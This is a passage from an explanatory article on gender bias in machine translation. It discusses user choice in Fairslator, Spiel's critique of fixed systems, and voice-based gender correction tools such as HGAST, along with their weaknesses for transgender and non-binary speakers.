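Tags solve the problem of conflicting examples, but translators still have to write enough examples of each style, and they find rare styles the hardest to write correctly. Somebody also has to choose the tag for each new text. A company with a style guide can choose once for all its texts, while someone who pastes a paragraph into a free translation service may not know that the choice exists.

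### Letting the user decide

Michal Měchura, who created Fairslator, argues that a system that picks a gender for an ambiguous source makes an arbitrary and unjustified decision about a person. More training pairs cannot supply the missing fact, so Fairslator asks the user. In the proceedings of the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies*, he describes a new version that will prepare alternative wordings in advance, so users can accept or reject each with one click. It would also handle other arbitrary choices, such as formal or informal address.

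Google, Microsoft and Apple have introduced gender alternatives that follow the same principle. Asking about each person's gender is also more practical than listing every combination. For the professor and the kid, two questions would replace a list of nine Spanish versions.

This approach fits the evidence that people want different forms in different settings. It works best for users who write about themselves, because they know which form is right. Someone who translates a news report about a stranger may have no more information than the system does. A user who can't read the target language may never notice a wrong form if the tool doesn't flag it.

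Many translations are never reviewed. Streaming services, for example, release programmes in many countries at once and, as Daems and colleagues point out, increasingly rely on automatic subtitles. The viewer can't answer a question about Cal's pronouns for every line, so the system uses its default, which still depends on the training data. Offering a choice between alternatives also requires a system that can write them, and it needs examples to do so, at least for forms that are new or need a different sentence structure.

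User choice can therefore supply facts and preferences that the source leaves out, while better data can improve the options users are offered and the translation they get when they don't choose.

### Changing concepts and fixed systems

Katta Spiel, who studies technology and marginalised groups at TU Wien, raised a deeper objection in the keynote "Dynamic Concepts — Static Machines" at the same workshop. Spiel argues that computer scientists instinctively respond to problems with minority genders by looking for solutions, including new algorithms, corrections before or after translation, and additional or synthetic data. All of these are based on the assumption that a gender-inclusive end state exists and that engineering can reach it.

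Spiel sees a "fundamental mismatch" between the rigid constraints of any machine-based approach and concepts such as gender, which change through social life. On this view, a larger corpus would have the same problem as earlier approaches. Spiel wants researchers to reconsider which goals they share and what else they could offer in a polarised world.

The variety of German and Dutch forms supports part of this argument. A corpus built now would record "hen", "die" and "-ens" while speakers are still deciding whether to keep them. Some of these forms could be outdated or unwelcome by the time a system trained on the corpus was widely used.

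The obvious way to keep a system open to change is to update it regularly. Developers already replace their systems often, and placeholders like those in Neo-GATE or a separate rewriter make gender-fair forms easier to change. Refusing to collect gender-fair data would not keep a system open to change, because the system would continue to learn masculine defaults from older texts.

Updating a dataset does more to keep it current than to resolve concerns about its categories. Someone must still decide which genders each new version labels and which forms count as correct, and the people it describes may reject those decisions. The workshop in Austria, whose results Spiel helped write up, partly addresses this problem by involving those people before anyone chooses the forms.

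### Correction from the speaker's voice

Some tools infer gender from speech to try to avoid both needing new training data and asking the user. HGAST (Hierarchical Gender Arbitration for Speech Translation), which the Indian Institute of Technology Indore announced in September 2026, corrects translations from English into Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati. In Hindi, "I went" is "gaya" for a male speaker and "gayi" for a female one, but translation systems often use the male form for women.

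HGAST works on the output of an existing system without retraining it. According to Free Press Journal's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool HGAST To Fix Gender Bias* (2026), the tool first classifies the speaker's voice as male or female, then checks which verb form the sentence needs. A language model makes approved word substitutions, and a last step checks that the meaning and grammar are otherwise unchanged. Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026) reports that HGAST's accuracy for female speakers is up to 98.88% in Hindi and 100% in Marathi.

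These results show that missing information about a person's gender can matter more than missing sentence pairs. The feminine verb forms are ordinary Hindi, and the recording contains a clue to the speaker's gender that written English lacks. But that clue doesn't help with the gender of a colleague or a group of students the speaker mentions.

The method also assumes that everyone is male or female and that the voice reveals which. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* warns that speech translation can misgender people through assumptions about their voices as well as through masculine defaults. A tool using this method could give a transgender woman with a low voice masculine verbs, the error it is meant to prevent, and would give a non-binary speaker either masculine or feminine forms, both of them wrong.

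*Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) acknowledges that voice is an unreliable guide to gender for transgender people and children. Its system translates English speech into Spanish and Italian, and has an automatic mode that guesses the speaker's gender from the recording. Users can override the guess by selecting masculine or feminine forms, but the system has no neutral mode.
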